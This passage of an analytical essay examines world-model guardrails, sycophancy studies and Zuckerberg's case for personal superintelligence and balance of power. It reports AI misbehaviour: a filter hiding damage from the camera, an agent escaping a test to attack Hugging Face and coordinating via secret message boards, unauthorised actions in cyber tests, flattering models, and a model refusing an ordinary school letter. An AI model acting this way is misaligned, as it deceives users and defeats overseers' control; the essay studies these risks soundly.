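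In 600 simulated episodes of long manipulation tasks, the complete system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the shield alone. It succeeded 3 points more often than ranking without the shield, a difference that Zhong and colleagues say was not statistically significant. The share of collisions that it failed to predict fell from 21 to 14 per cent. They say they compared these rates "at matched recall", which is puzzling, since recall is normally one minus the share missed. Even at the lower rate, a guardrail relying on the learned predictions alone would have missed about one collision in seven. They say that every guarantee comes from the shield, not the world model.

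The parking study compared the approaches directly. A penalty of the kind LeCun proposed often failed, while a rule that rejected plans outright did much better once it included a margin for the model's errors. LeCun could adopt such rules and keep the rest of his design, but its safety would then depend on the margins as well as the rules.

### What the guarantees assume

The calibration guarantee covers the next plan only if that plan resembles the recorded ones, and a planner does not pick its plans at random. With the trailer, the parking planner considered 640 candidate plans in each search round. If 5 per cent of them, or 32 plans, fell outside the margin, the planner might give an unusually low cost to any whose error hid an obstacle. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover every candidate at once, and that it holds for the chosen plan only if that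 plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs. They took those runs from recorded expert and controller driving, not from the planner's own choices.

The guarantee has other limits. It covers errors in predicted motion but not in recognising obstacles, and it assumes that the obstacles stay still. It also applies to plans that the vehicle carries out to the end, but in the tests the vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds. The absence of violations therefore supports the claim that the shield worked in these car parks more strongly than the theorem does.

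Kim, Yuceel and colleagues also froze the world model after training it, and Nath and colleagues froze the image encoder before training their classifier. Freezing avoids applying a fixed cost to a representation that keeps changing. LeCun's agent would keep learning, so it would need recalibrating whenever its world model changed.

Nath and colleagues' margins would shrink if the model's errors became smaller, but Cheung and He found that better predictions do not reliably produce better plans. They continued training LeWorldModel and measured its error in predicting the next state and its success at planning. On Push-T, the first round of extra training cut the error by 32 per cent and raised success from 90 to about 94 per cent. Four more rounds cut the error by a further 11 per cent, but success hardly changed. Across the 15 saved versions, the correlation between error and success was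 −0.010, or practically none. In another task, steering through a doorway between two rooms, the error fell by 93 per cent and success did not measurably change.

Cheung and He also found that the original model did worst where it had the least data. It succeeded in all the Push-T runs that began with the block in a common position and in 80 per cent of those that began with it in a rare one. Raising the share of rare positions in the training data from 27 to 44 per cent did not clearly improve planning. They measured only whether the planner reached its goal, so their results bear only indirectly on safety. Still, accidents are rare in most recordings unless engineers stage them, and a guardrail has to work in those situations.

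Their results also suggest caution about small differences between planners, such as the 7 points in Zhong and colleagues' results. When they changed only the random seed for the evaluation, the model's success rate in a cube task ranged from 58 to 84 per cent. The gap between 25 and 94 per cent in Nath and colleagues' cube task is much harder to explain by chance.

### From spilled rice to social harm

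All these safety tests involved hazards that engineers had already identified and could label. A simulator can measure whether a gripper is above 9 centimetres, and people can count grains of rice. Nobody has an equally clear label for deception, or for advice that slowly makes a person dependent. A classifier trained on people's ratings of such cases would run into the difficulties that Byrnes raised about teaching a machine to recognise joy.

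Calibration can also require failures. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy spilled rice 50 times to set their threshold, which did no harm. Engineers could not collect 50 real cases of an agent emptying its users' bank accounts. They could simulate the cases, but the margin would then cover only the kinds of fraud they simulated. Real fraudsters also change their methods once an agent starts blocking them, so later cases would not come from the same mix as the recorded ones.

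We can learn even less from these experiments about an agent that predicts how its overseers will react. The closest case was the vehicle on the hot plate, whose filter learned to keep the damage out of the camera's view. It did this without modeling an observer, because its score depended on what the camera showed. An agent that could also predict when people would inspect it would have more ways to keep damage out of sight.

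Engineers could test for this in a small simulation by adding a colleague with an off switch to the office, giving the planner its usual guardrails, and counting how often the lowest-cost plan keeps her away from the switch. None of the safety benchmarks described here includes a person whose actions the world model has to predict.

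## What does personal superintelligence ask AI to do, and for whom?

LeCun left open whose aims a machine should serve, and Zuckerberg's two letters begin with that question.

### The promise of July 2025

In Meta's first letter, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the open question was what people would direct it towards. He proposed an assistant for each person that would help them achieve their goals, create things, have adventures, be a better friend and become the person they aspire to be. He expected it to learn about its user partly through glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears.

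He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He neither named nor quoted anyone who wants this. He also combined two separate questions, who directs the AI and what the AI does. A company could automate most office work by selling every manager a personal agent to direct towards their own goals.

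Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, described the vision as aimed at the individual rather than society, and asked whether Meta shouldn't at least mention curing cancer. The 2026 letter mentions curing cancer, along with Zuckerberg's hope of curing or preventing all diseases this century.

The first letter discusses safety in one three-sentence passage. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it chose to open-source. In the third sentence, which begins with "Still", he argued that a free society requires Meta to empower people as much as possible. He named none of the concerns, and the word "alignment" does not appear in the letter.

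### The definition of August 2026

Zuckerberg gave a definition a year later, in a section of the second letter headed "Alignment With People and Addressing Existential Risk". He wrote that most labs treat alignment as a defensive measure for "enforcing a centralized set of values". His example was a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because, he wrote, it thought standardised testing was unethical. He didn't name the model or say where the story came from, so readers can't check what the user asked for or how the model explained its refusal.

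He defined alignment instead as "ensuring that agents share a person's goals and values, not our company's", and towards the end of the letter as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". The two definitions differ slightly. A travel agent can help a customer get to Paris without wanting to go there, but an agent that shared the customer's values might point out that the cheap flight leaves on her mother's birthday.

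Both versions are limited by what Zuckerberg calls "important legal and safety boundaries", which he does not list. Elsewhere in the letter he wants labs to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, so helping with a bioweapon presumably crosses those boundaries. But he also warns against restricting what individuals can do with AI, and many requests fall between a bioweapon and a school letter. If a user wants a leaflet telling parents that a safe vaccine is dangerous, the definition does not settle whether the agent should treat this as one of society's "diverse goals and views" or as a breach of a safety boundary. Austin (2026), Meta's former vice president of civil rights, asked in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* what happens if people value bullying, harassment or misinformation.

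Somebody at Meta will have to set the boundaries for every user. Those boundaries are therefore also a centralised set of values, though Zuckerberg clearly wants a shorter set than he thinks his competitors have.

He also doesn't explain how the agent would learn a person's goals. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 12 uses of the word "alignment" in the letter and found no technical method. An agent could learn its user's goals from explicit instructions, from ratings, or from watching the user all day through a pair of glasses, and each method might lead it to quite different conclusions.

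### Can one system be good to everyone?

Zuckerberg argues for many personal agents because he thinks a single system could not serve everyone. Two weeks before the letter appeared, he called it "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*. In the letter, he argues that people have different values and would make different trade-offs, and that no technology can align with opposing values at once. He concludes that any single system would have to put some values first and so be "incapable of being benevolent to everyone".

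The premises are hard to dispute. If one neighbour wants a street closed to cars and another wants to drive down it, no system can satisfy both. But the conclusion about benevolence does not follow. A father whose two children want the same toy will disappoint one of them and can still care about both. A single system also would not have to choose a way of life for everyone. It could let people run their own lives and settle only the conflicts between them, much as the law does in a liberal state. Zuckerberg has a better point if he means that whoever wrote the system's ranking of values would have enormous power, but that is an objection to the people in charge and would apply even if everyone's values agreed.

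Personal agents wouldn't resolve conflicts like the two neighbours' disagreement about the street. Zuckerberg's theory of safety is that competing agents will check one another. For this reason, Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* accuses him of treating safety as a question of who holds power rather than whether people can control the systems.

The same difficulty arises within one person. People hold opposing values and want incompatible things, so an agent that serves a single user still has to put some of that user's goals ahead of others.

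### What a user asks for, wants, values and needs

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put questions to chatbots. In one, a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. A model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship beyond money.

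Suppose this user has a personal agent and tells it to write the girlfriend a message about a job interview that never took place. The agent could serve any of four things:

| What the agent serves | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what the user tells it to do | Writes a convincing message |
| Wants: what the user feels like having now | Writes the message and adds that the pretence is understandable |
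| Considered values: what the user would endorse after thinking it over | Asks whether the user wants to go on lying to someone they love, and offers to help with a confession |
| Welfare: what would make the user's life go well | Presses for a confession, or refuses to help, if it predicts that the lie will end badly |

Zuckerberg's wording points to each of these at different times. In July 2025 he promised to help people become who they aspire to be, which is about considered values. In August 2026 he wrote that the agent would work around the clock to improve its user's relationships, health and finances, which sounds like welfare. Five weeks later, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote on X that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask", which is about instructions.

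Zuckerberg partly settles what happens when they conflict. He writes in the second letter that there is no single objective answer to how people define the best life, and that people should decide what matters in their own lives. That rules out an agent that overrides its user for the user's own good. In the school letter he goes further and counts a model's refusal, on ethical grounds, to follow a user's instruction as a failure of alignment. He gives no example of an agent that rightly questions a legal request because it conflicts with something the user cares about more. Going by the one case he offers, the agent should write the message about the interview, because the lie is legal and a refusal would put the developer's view of honesty above the user's. The definition does not take the girlfriend into account.

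There is a good argument for having agents follow instructions, because an agent that acted on its own idea of a person's welfare would in practice get that idea from the company that trained it. Most people who ask for help with a letter want only the letter. An agent could also ask one awkward question and then do as it was told, which would raise the user's deeper values but leave the decision to the user. Zuckerberg's definition allows this, since it includes sharing a person's values. He expects users' preferences to keep agents aligned, so whether Meta would build such an agent depends on whether users like being asked.

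### The adoption argument

His argument has three steps.

1. People will not adopt agents that they do not trust with sensitive details and tasks.
2. People will not trust agents that act against their interests.
3. Therefore, if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests.

In the September post he argued that labs have "a strong natural incentive" to make their models more aligned and that any lab neglecting alignment will fall behind. Free Press Journal's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* described this as pushing back against calls to pause work on capabilities until safety research catches up. The argument matters for policy because, if customers reliably punish labs for misaligned agents, there is less need for anyone else to do so.

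The conclusion follows if the first two steps hold without exception. Elsewhere in the letter, Zuckerberg treats it as true "by definition" that agents that billions of people trust must be aligned with people's interests. But if "aligned" means widely used, nothing a widely used agent does could count as misaligned. The argument is more interesting as a prediction about how people behave.

The link between trust and adoption is plausible for some uses and weak for others. People use many services they don't much trust, because the services are free, their friends or employer use them, or the alternatives are worse. Someone who lets an agent plan dinner for years but never gives it a bank password would still count as one of the billions of users. What people let their agents do would be a better measure of trust than how many people have one.

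An experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this step some support. In it, 801 people imagined that they were in a personal dispute and read a reply about it. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less and were less inclined to come back for more, as Zuckerberg would expect. But the advice changed their view of the dispute just as much, so an agent could affect its users' lives considerably before they trusted it.

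Adoption also describes users as a group, so it can stay high even when an agent harms some of them. If an agent with three billion users did serious harm to one in every thousand, three million people would be worse off and the number of users would hardly change.

### Do people trust the agents that serve them?

The step from interests to trust is the weakest, because people can only withdraw trust over something they notice and mind. Cheng and colleagues mainly studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,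 2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists three of Meta's Llama models among the 11. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may differ in the models people use now.

They then tested the effects of flattery by asking 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified for some participants and as unjustified for the others. People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. According to Stanford, participants judged the two versions to be equally objective.

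So a model that made people worse at settling their quarrels gained trust, whereas on Zuckerberg's account it should have lost it. There are two reasons for caution. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some participants who ended up feeling justified may have been justified. They also compared the model with one that disapproved of everyone, and people might reasonably prefer flattery to constant disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that users tended to read neutral replies as approval.

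Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, which set out several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one, which argued back. They gave 500 people a short conversation with each, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

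That result partly supports Zuckerberg. Nearly half the participants did not want a flatterer, and a personal agent, unlike a system with only one manner, could give each participant the manner they preferred. But the result also weakens the adoption argument, because more than half chose on grounds other than the quality of the advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues had some of 1,364 people discuss personal matters with one of these AIs every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. These differences are small. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI did not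 make people blame the other person in a conflict any more than one with the neutral AI did, which suggests that the disapproving model may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found. Even mild harm over several weeks fits the adoption argument poorly, because few people would trace a slight dissatisfaction with their friends to a chatbot they enjoy using.

All these experiments tested open flattery, which users can see on the screen. They did not test an agent that steers people covertly. If an agent left certain stories out of a user's morning news summary, the user would see nothing to distrust without knowing which stories were missing.

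An agent's popularity is better evidence that it serves its users' interests if bad agents rarely become popular. Suppose a new agent has a 50 per cent chance of serving its users' interests, and 90 per cent of the agents that do so catch on. If users see through the bad ones, so that only 10 per cent of those catch on, then an agent that has caught on has a 90 per cent chance of serving its users. If 80 per cent of the bad ones catch on, the chance is only 53 per cent. If they all catch on, because people enjoy flattery, it falls to 47 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Zuckerberg's argument depends on something like the first case, and the experiments on flattery point towards the others.

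### Would billions of users find the faults?

Zuckerberg can reply that he wrote "using and scrutinizing", not just using. A lab has at most a few thousand testers, who try what they think of. Billions of people will ask an agent things no tester would have imagined, and some of them will complain loudly when it fails. He and LeCun make the same argument about the security of open-source software. Adam Thierer made a similar argument in a friendly review for *National Review*, quoted in The Week's *Meta*, asking why society shouldn't allow experimentation and deal with problems as they arise.

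Users do notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments from ChatGPT users who recognised it by stock openings such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic". Some checked ChatGPT's answers against other chatbots, Google and books. Others compared successive releases, and one pretended to be a different person to see whether the answer would change. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a public backlash over its flattery, which is the kind of correction Zuckerberg has in mind.

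A small experiment partly supports this reply. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with a more flattering chatbot and a less flattering one. They felt that the less flattering one offered more alternative ideas and improved their work more, so they did prefer the one that helped them. But when asked what set the two apart, half said they had noticed no difference.

People can check a chatbot's help with a problem by seeing whether their work improves, but they rarely have such a check on what it says about a quarrel with a partner. The update that OpenAI withdrew flattered so crudely that people could see it in a single reply. Cheng and colleagues still found ordinary levels of flattery in the 11 models they tested, several of them already widely used, by comparing the models' answers to 11,587 prompts with human judgments. Someone who asks about one quarrel and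 is told they were right has no such comparison.

The comparison with software bugs also fails because users respond differently to the two kinds of fault. Someone whose program crashes wants the crash fixed and may report it, but someone whom an agent has flattered may rate the answer highly. Developers train models partly on such ratings, so more users can mean more ratings that favour flattery. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on these ratings has probably already pushed models towards telling people what they want to hear.

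Zuckerberg's privacy promise makes it harder to scrutinize agents across many users. He wants agents to have a fully private mode in which not even Meta can see the conversations. Users have good reason to want that, but nobody could then compare a million conversations and find that the agent gives the same bad advice to one kind of person. Each of those people would see only a single piece of advice that didn't work out. Researchers could still test the underlying model with made-up questions, but an agent that had spent two years learning about one user might behave differently from that model.

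The Stanford researchers found that they could make a model more critical just by telling it to begin its answer with "wait a minute". In their 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may stop preferring flattery once they can see it, just as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. If so, publishing tests of how much each agent flatters its users would help people trust the agents that serve their interests, as Zuckerberg's argument requires. The researchers doubt that market forces alone will be enough, and propose that regulators could require audits of models' behaviour before release. In his September post, Zuckerberg also called for more independent evaluators and wrote that Meta already uses them in several areas. He recommends them as good practice for a lab, but his test for whether alignment has been solved still relies on the users.

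## Would giving everyone a superintelligence keep people in control?

Even if every agent served its user perfectly, users would still want incompatible things, and a few would want to hurt people. Zuckerberg expects the agents to restrain one another, and he calls this balance of power the foundation of safety. He first proposed this in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarised on 28 July. His second letter developed the idea two weeks later.

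The argument has four steps.

1. No AI system can be good to everyone, because people's interests and values conflict.
2. People with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other", as they do in markets and democratic government.
3. They can do this only if nobody is far more powerful than everyone else.
4. Superintelligence will bring great power, so the safest course is to give it to everyone.

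Zuckerberg concludes that the most dangerous thing a leading lab could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself, since no other system could check them. He would like to see several leading labs whose models have different values.

### The case against a monopoly

Many people share Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power, including some who reject his remedy. Brandtzaeg (2026) agrees in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that a single centralised superintelligence would create extraordinary possibilities for authoritarian control. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare a state with sole control of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. They argue that even trying to gain sole control would be dangerous, because rivals would sabotage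 or attack the project before it succeeded. Wang took charge of Meta's AI work a few months after the paper came out.

Even a well-meaning person with a monopoly on superintelligence could go on making the same mistake for decades if no one could remove them. This is a good reason to keep power divided, but there are many ways to do that besides giving everyone the most capable systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that several states hold advanced AI and deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening sabotage, while all of them keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists. The researchers reject a policy of no restrictions as neither credible nor coherent. Zuckerberg doesn't go that far, since he accepts some safety limits, but he compares a world where one party has superintelligence with a world where everyone does, and doesn't consider the arrangements in between.

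### Lawyers, businesses and hackers

He makes that comparison in three thought experiments.

If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he writes, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today. This is his best example, because many tenants face their landlord's lawyer without one of their own, and a free and excellent lawyer would help them greatly. But it works partly because courts already have a neutral judge and rules that both sides must follow. The judge could also become a bottleneck. People will file more lawsuits when drafting one costs almost nothing, and a human judge can't answer each one in seconds as an agent can. The resulting backlog would help anyone who gains from delay.

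In the second experiment, a single business with superintelligence outcompetes all the others, whereas general access makes the economy more dynamic. Giving every firm the same tool removes that tool as an advantage, but it makes the remaining advantages matter more. Suppose a small bookshop and a large online retailer both have agents that choose stock and write advertisements perfectly. The retailer still has its warehouses and cheap credit, and the shop can no longer win by having the cleverer owner. Zuckerberg expects small groups to run companies at significant scale, which is plausible in trades such as design that need little except ideas. A market can also survive many failures, because if a firm misjudges its customers and closes, other firms can try something else.

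Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example is harder to assess. He argues that one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, it would "help harden and update every system". However, an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender missed. Suppose a hospital has 200 connected devices and, after its agent has done its best, each has a 1 per cent chance of still containing a flaw that an attacker's agent can find. If the flaws are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one device is vulnerable. If the agent reduces the chance per device to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent. So Zuckerberg could be right, but only if AI makes defence extremely thorough.

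Giving everyone a superintelligence wouldn't by itself keep people in control. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, while the software that runs critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades because the system must keep running or the developer has gone out of business. If everyone's agent can find a flaw in a water plant's software but the operator can't install a fix until the next shutdown, equal access helps the attacker.

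Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He proposes that labs help the government harden critical systems and hand over unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can find and fix flaws early. He writes that in the long run, once AI makes most of the world's code verifiably secure, it will be "definitively true" that wide access makes systems more secure. That leaves open how dangerous the years before then would be. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is more useful to ask whether AI will shift the advantage than which side has it. If the argument about patches is right, AI could shift it towards defenders of browsers and towards attackers of water plants.

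One recent case supports Zuckerberg. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that should have been in an isolated test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed commercial tools such as Anthropic's Claude Opus treated its logs as potentially malicious. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could download and run itself. This is good evidence that restrictions can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence that wide access prevents attacks, because Hugging Face was using the model to work out what had already happened.

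### The example he leaves out

Zuckerberg offers no thought experiment about biology, and one would probably end badly. If everyone had a superintelligent virologist, many more people could design a terrible pathogen. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions while the virus spread. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose spreading a technology widely when it favours defence, and restricting it when it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

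The evidence on biology is still limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it, and lists how to steer the balance between attack and defense as an open question.

Zuckerberg calls for humility because there are few precedents. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious problems, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change strategy if harmful examples emerge.

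The point about money is more reassuring about criminals than about people who want to kill. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The rarity of such motives also becomes less reassuring as access spreads. If one person in 100 million would start an epidemic given the means, an agent with three billion users would have 30 such users. An agent that refused to help, as Zuckerberg would presumably want, would stop many of them, but that protection would come from the refusal and not from a balance of power between users.

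Platformer objects that he never explains how his framework would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for examples of harm makes sense if the first one is likely to be small.

His discussion of misuse also depends on inequality, whereas in the thought experiments safety comes from everyone having the same thing. He writes that defenders against criminals and terrorists "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", including more compute and sometimes better models. Yet he warns that governments may become tyrannical. Both concerns can be met if the police are stronger than any criminal and the public can still control the police. Democracies have long tried to arrange this through courts, elections and a free press, and it isn't obvious how much a personal agent adds.

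### The same agent with more compute

Everyone could have access to the same model but very different amounts of compute to run it. Zuckerberg promises a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more compute. He writes that the auction will guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable".

Brandtzaeg objects that an auction measures value by what people will pay. If a patient with a rare disease can afford £2 for an hour of computing and an investment fund bids £200, the fund gets the hour, even if the patient needs it far more. He adds that the companies that own the data centres would still decide which models exist, what they cost and how they behave, and calls the result "an illusion of decentralization".

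Unequal compute matters more when extra thinking keeps helping. In a dispute over a £500 deposit, an hour of computing might find every useful argument, so a landlord who bought a thousand hours would gain no advantage over the tenant. In a patent case with millions of documents, a thousand hours might turn up the one that decides it, and a small inventor with the free version would lose to a large company. Giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer would therefore help most in simple cases, which is still valuable because most people's legal problems are simple.

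Compute also affects who can improve the models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how states could use rules built into AI chips to stop any one state getting too far ahead. A state with more compute can use AI to find better algorithms, which give it better AI research assistants, which find still better algorithms. One remedy the paper discusses is an enforceable rule that states share access to leading models, perhaps at a market price. But even with equally capable AI, some states could get ahead for other reasons, and individuals would start with far larger differences than states.

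### LeCun's open assistants

LeCun reached a similar conclusion before Zuckerberg did, through concerns about culture and the press. He told Fridman in 2024 that concentrating power in proprietary AI systems was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects AI assistants to handle all our dealings with the digital world. If a few companies own the assistants, they will decide what most people read. He wrote on his Harvard slides that the platforms therefore had to be open source, or a few companies on the American West Coast or in China would control everyone's culture.

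LeCun proposed that many groups around the world train a common base model together. Linguistic, cultural and interest groups would then adapt it to their own needs, and companies could build private products on top. He still argues for this. According to French Tech Journal's *"LLM-pilled"*, he told the VivaTech conference that every model has an implicit bias, as every newspaper does, and that without a variety of assistants on an open foundation "culture is in big trouble" and so is democracy. He is promoting Project Tapestry, which uses federated learning to let many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he compared AI with the printing press.

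The newspaper comparison is a strong argument for variety. A reader with several papers can notice what one has left out, and nobody has to decide in advance which paper is right. Safety is different, because one dangerous system can do harm however many good ones there are. LeCun seems to recognise this, since his Harvard slides combine varied assistants with shared guardrail objectives.

Such guardrails are hard to maintain in an open model. LeCun's design stops the agent from changing its guardrails, but a person who has downloaded the agent can delete them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that anyone who holds a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, and that nobody can recall the parameters once they are released. They want states to agree never to release models that match expert virologists.

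LeCun would also rely on his AI police to stop bad people who have powerful AI. Police forces work partly because they are better organised and equipped than most criminals. His answer, like Zuckerberg's remarks on misuse, therefore requires defenders to have more power than everyone else. It also works only if attacks are slow enough for someone to intervene.

### Would the agents go on checking each other?

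Competition can keep rivals in balance while making all of them less careful. After Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, former OpenAI employee Adler wrote, as quoted by Futurism, that no lab had a solution to alignment and "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time". He also argued that a provider with strict usage policies would lose customers to providers without them. In his second letter, Zuckerberg adds to the pressure to race by writing that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership.

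The same pressure would apply to users. Suppose two rival shopkeepers have agents that set their prices. One approves each change herself, while the other lets the agent change prices every minute. The first will lose sales until she also stops checking. Both agents have behaved properly and neither shop has an advantage, but the owners no longer make the decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen across whole economies and in armies, through many small decisions that each seem sensible. People would gradually lose control even though every individual and company had a loyal agent.

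Zuckerberg also assumes that agents will oppose each other because their users do. According to Platformer, OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack revealed that its agents had set up secret message boards to coordinate as they hacked their way out of the test environment, and set up new ones after OpenAI deleted the first. This shows that agents can organise without being asked to and can persist after their developer intervenes. It doesn't show that agents working for rival users would cooperate, because these agents all came from one company and were in the same test.

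Having many labs is a better safeguard if their models fail in different ways. Suppose each of three labs' models has a 10 per cent chance of missing a particular kind of attack. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if the failures are independent, but that could rise to one time in ten if they share a cause. By August 2026, according to The Indian Express, agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had all taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Zuckerberg wants to protect distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, and he notes that labs copy each other's innovations within months. Distillation and copying help smaller labs keep up, but they also make the models more alike.

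*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that with so many agents at work, their interactions may cause harm even when no single agent is especially dangerous. People also can't count on deterring a hostile agent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence needs an adversary who understands threats and changes course to avoid punishment. An AI that wanted to survive might change course if people threatened to switch it off, but that threat would lose its force once the AI had copied itself and secured its own electricity.

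### AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg considers the hardest case under the heading "Maintaining Control of Superintelligence". In July 2025 he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". A year later he described a dilemma about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. A lab that gives such a system too little compute will fall behind its competitors. But the system might find ways to get "100x or more intelligence" out of each gigawatt, and could have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute.

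His solution is that people must direct "the significant majority of intelligence" towards their own goals. He accepts that people would not direct a self-improving AI, because it is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". He argues that this isn't necessarily harmful, even if many people don't share those goals, as long as the overall balance of power favours people. He says labs should watch the system's objectives carefully, and coordinate and adjust if they see any sign of harmful behaviour.

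The definition is questionable. A lab could tell a system to make training cheaper and let it choose its own experiments. The system would then direct its own work toward a goal that people had chosen. Keeping it to that goal through many generations is a real problem, but labs can work on it. The definition treats the outcome as settled.

His own figure also shows how demanding the condition is. Let *f* be the share of the world's compute that the self-improving AI uses, and suppose it gets 100 times more intelligence from each unit than everyone else does. Its share of all effective intelligence is then

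100*f* / (100*f* + 1 − *f*)

With 10 per cent of compute, it has 10 units of effective intelligence and everyone else has 0.9, so it has about 92 per cent of the total. The two sides are equal when it has about 1 per cent of compute.

| Self-improving AI's share of compute | Its share of intelligence if it alone has the gain | Its share if everyone has the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% |
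| 0.5% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 10% |

Zuckerberg gives no figure for "significant majority". If it means two thirds, the self-improving AI can have at most about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, and if it means 90 per cent, about 0.1 per cent. A lab might be unable to keep up with its rivals on so little compute, and it couldn't know in advance how large the gain would be.

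The condition is about intelligence, but his proposal for meeting it is about compute. He wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough data centres to give self-improvement the compute it needs to stay competitive, while committing the significant majority of their compute to people's goals. By his own figure, a lab could commit 90 per cent of its compute to those goals and still leave people with 8 per cent of the intelligence. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the letter "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy", and building twice as many data centres and dividing them in the same way wouldn't increase people's share of the intelligence.

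Sharing the efficiency gain would help keep people in control. If the labs put the new methods into everyone's agents, a self-improving AI with 10 per cent of compute has 10 per cent of the intelligence, whether the gain is 100-fold or 1,000-fold. Partial sharing also helps, because the AI's share of intelligence depends on its efficiency relative to that of people's agents. With 10 per cent of compute, it has no more than a third of the total if it is at most 4.5 times as efficient as those agents.

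But the labs would have to share their improvements quickly. Suppose the system doubles its efficiency every month and still has 10 per cent of compute. If everyone else gets each improvement two months late, the system is always four times as efficient and has 31 per cent of the intelligence. If they get it six months late, the system is 64 times as efficient and has 88 per cent. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable", which gives every lab a reason to keep its best methods to itself for as long as it can.

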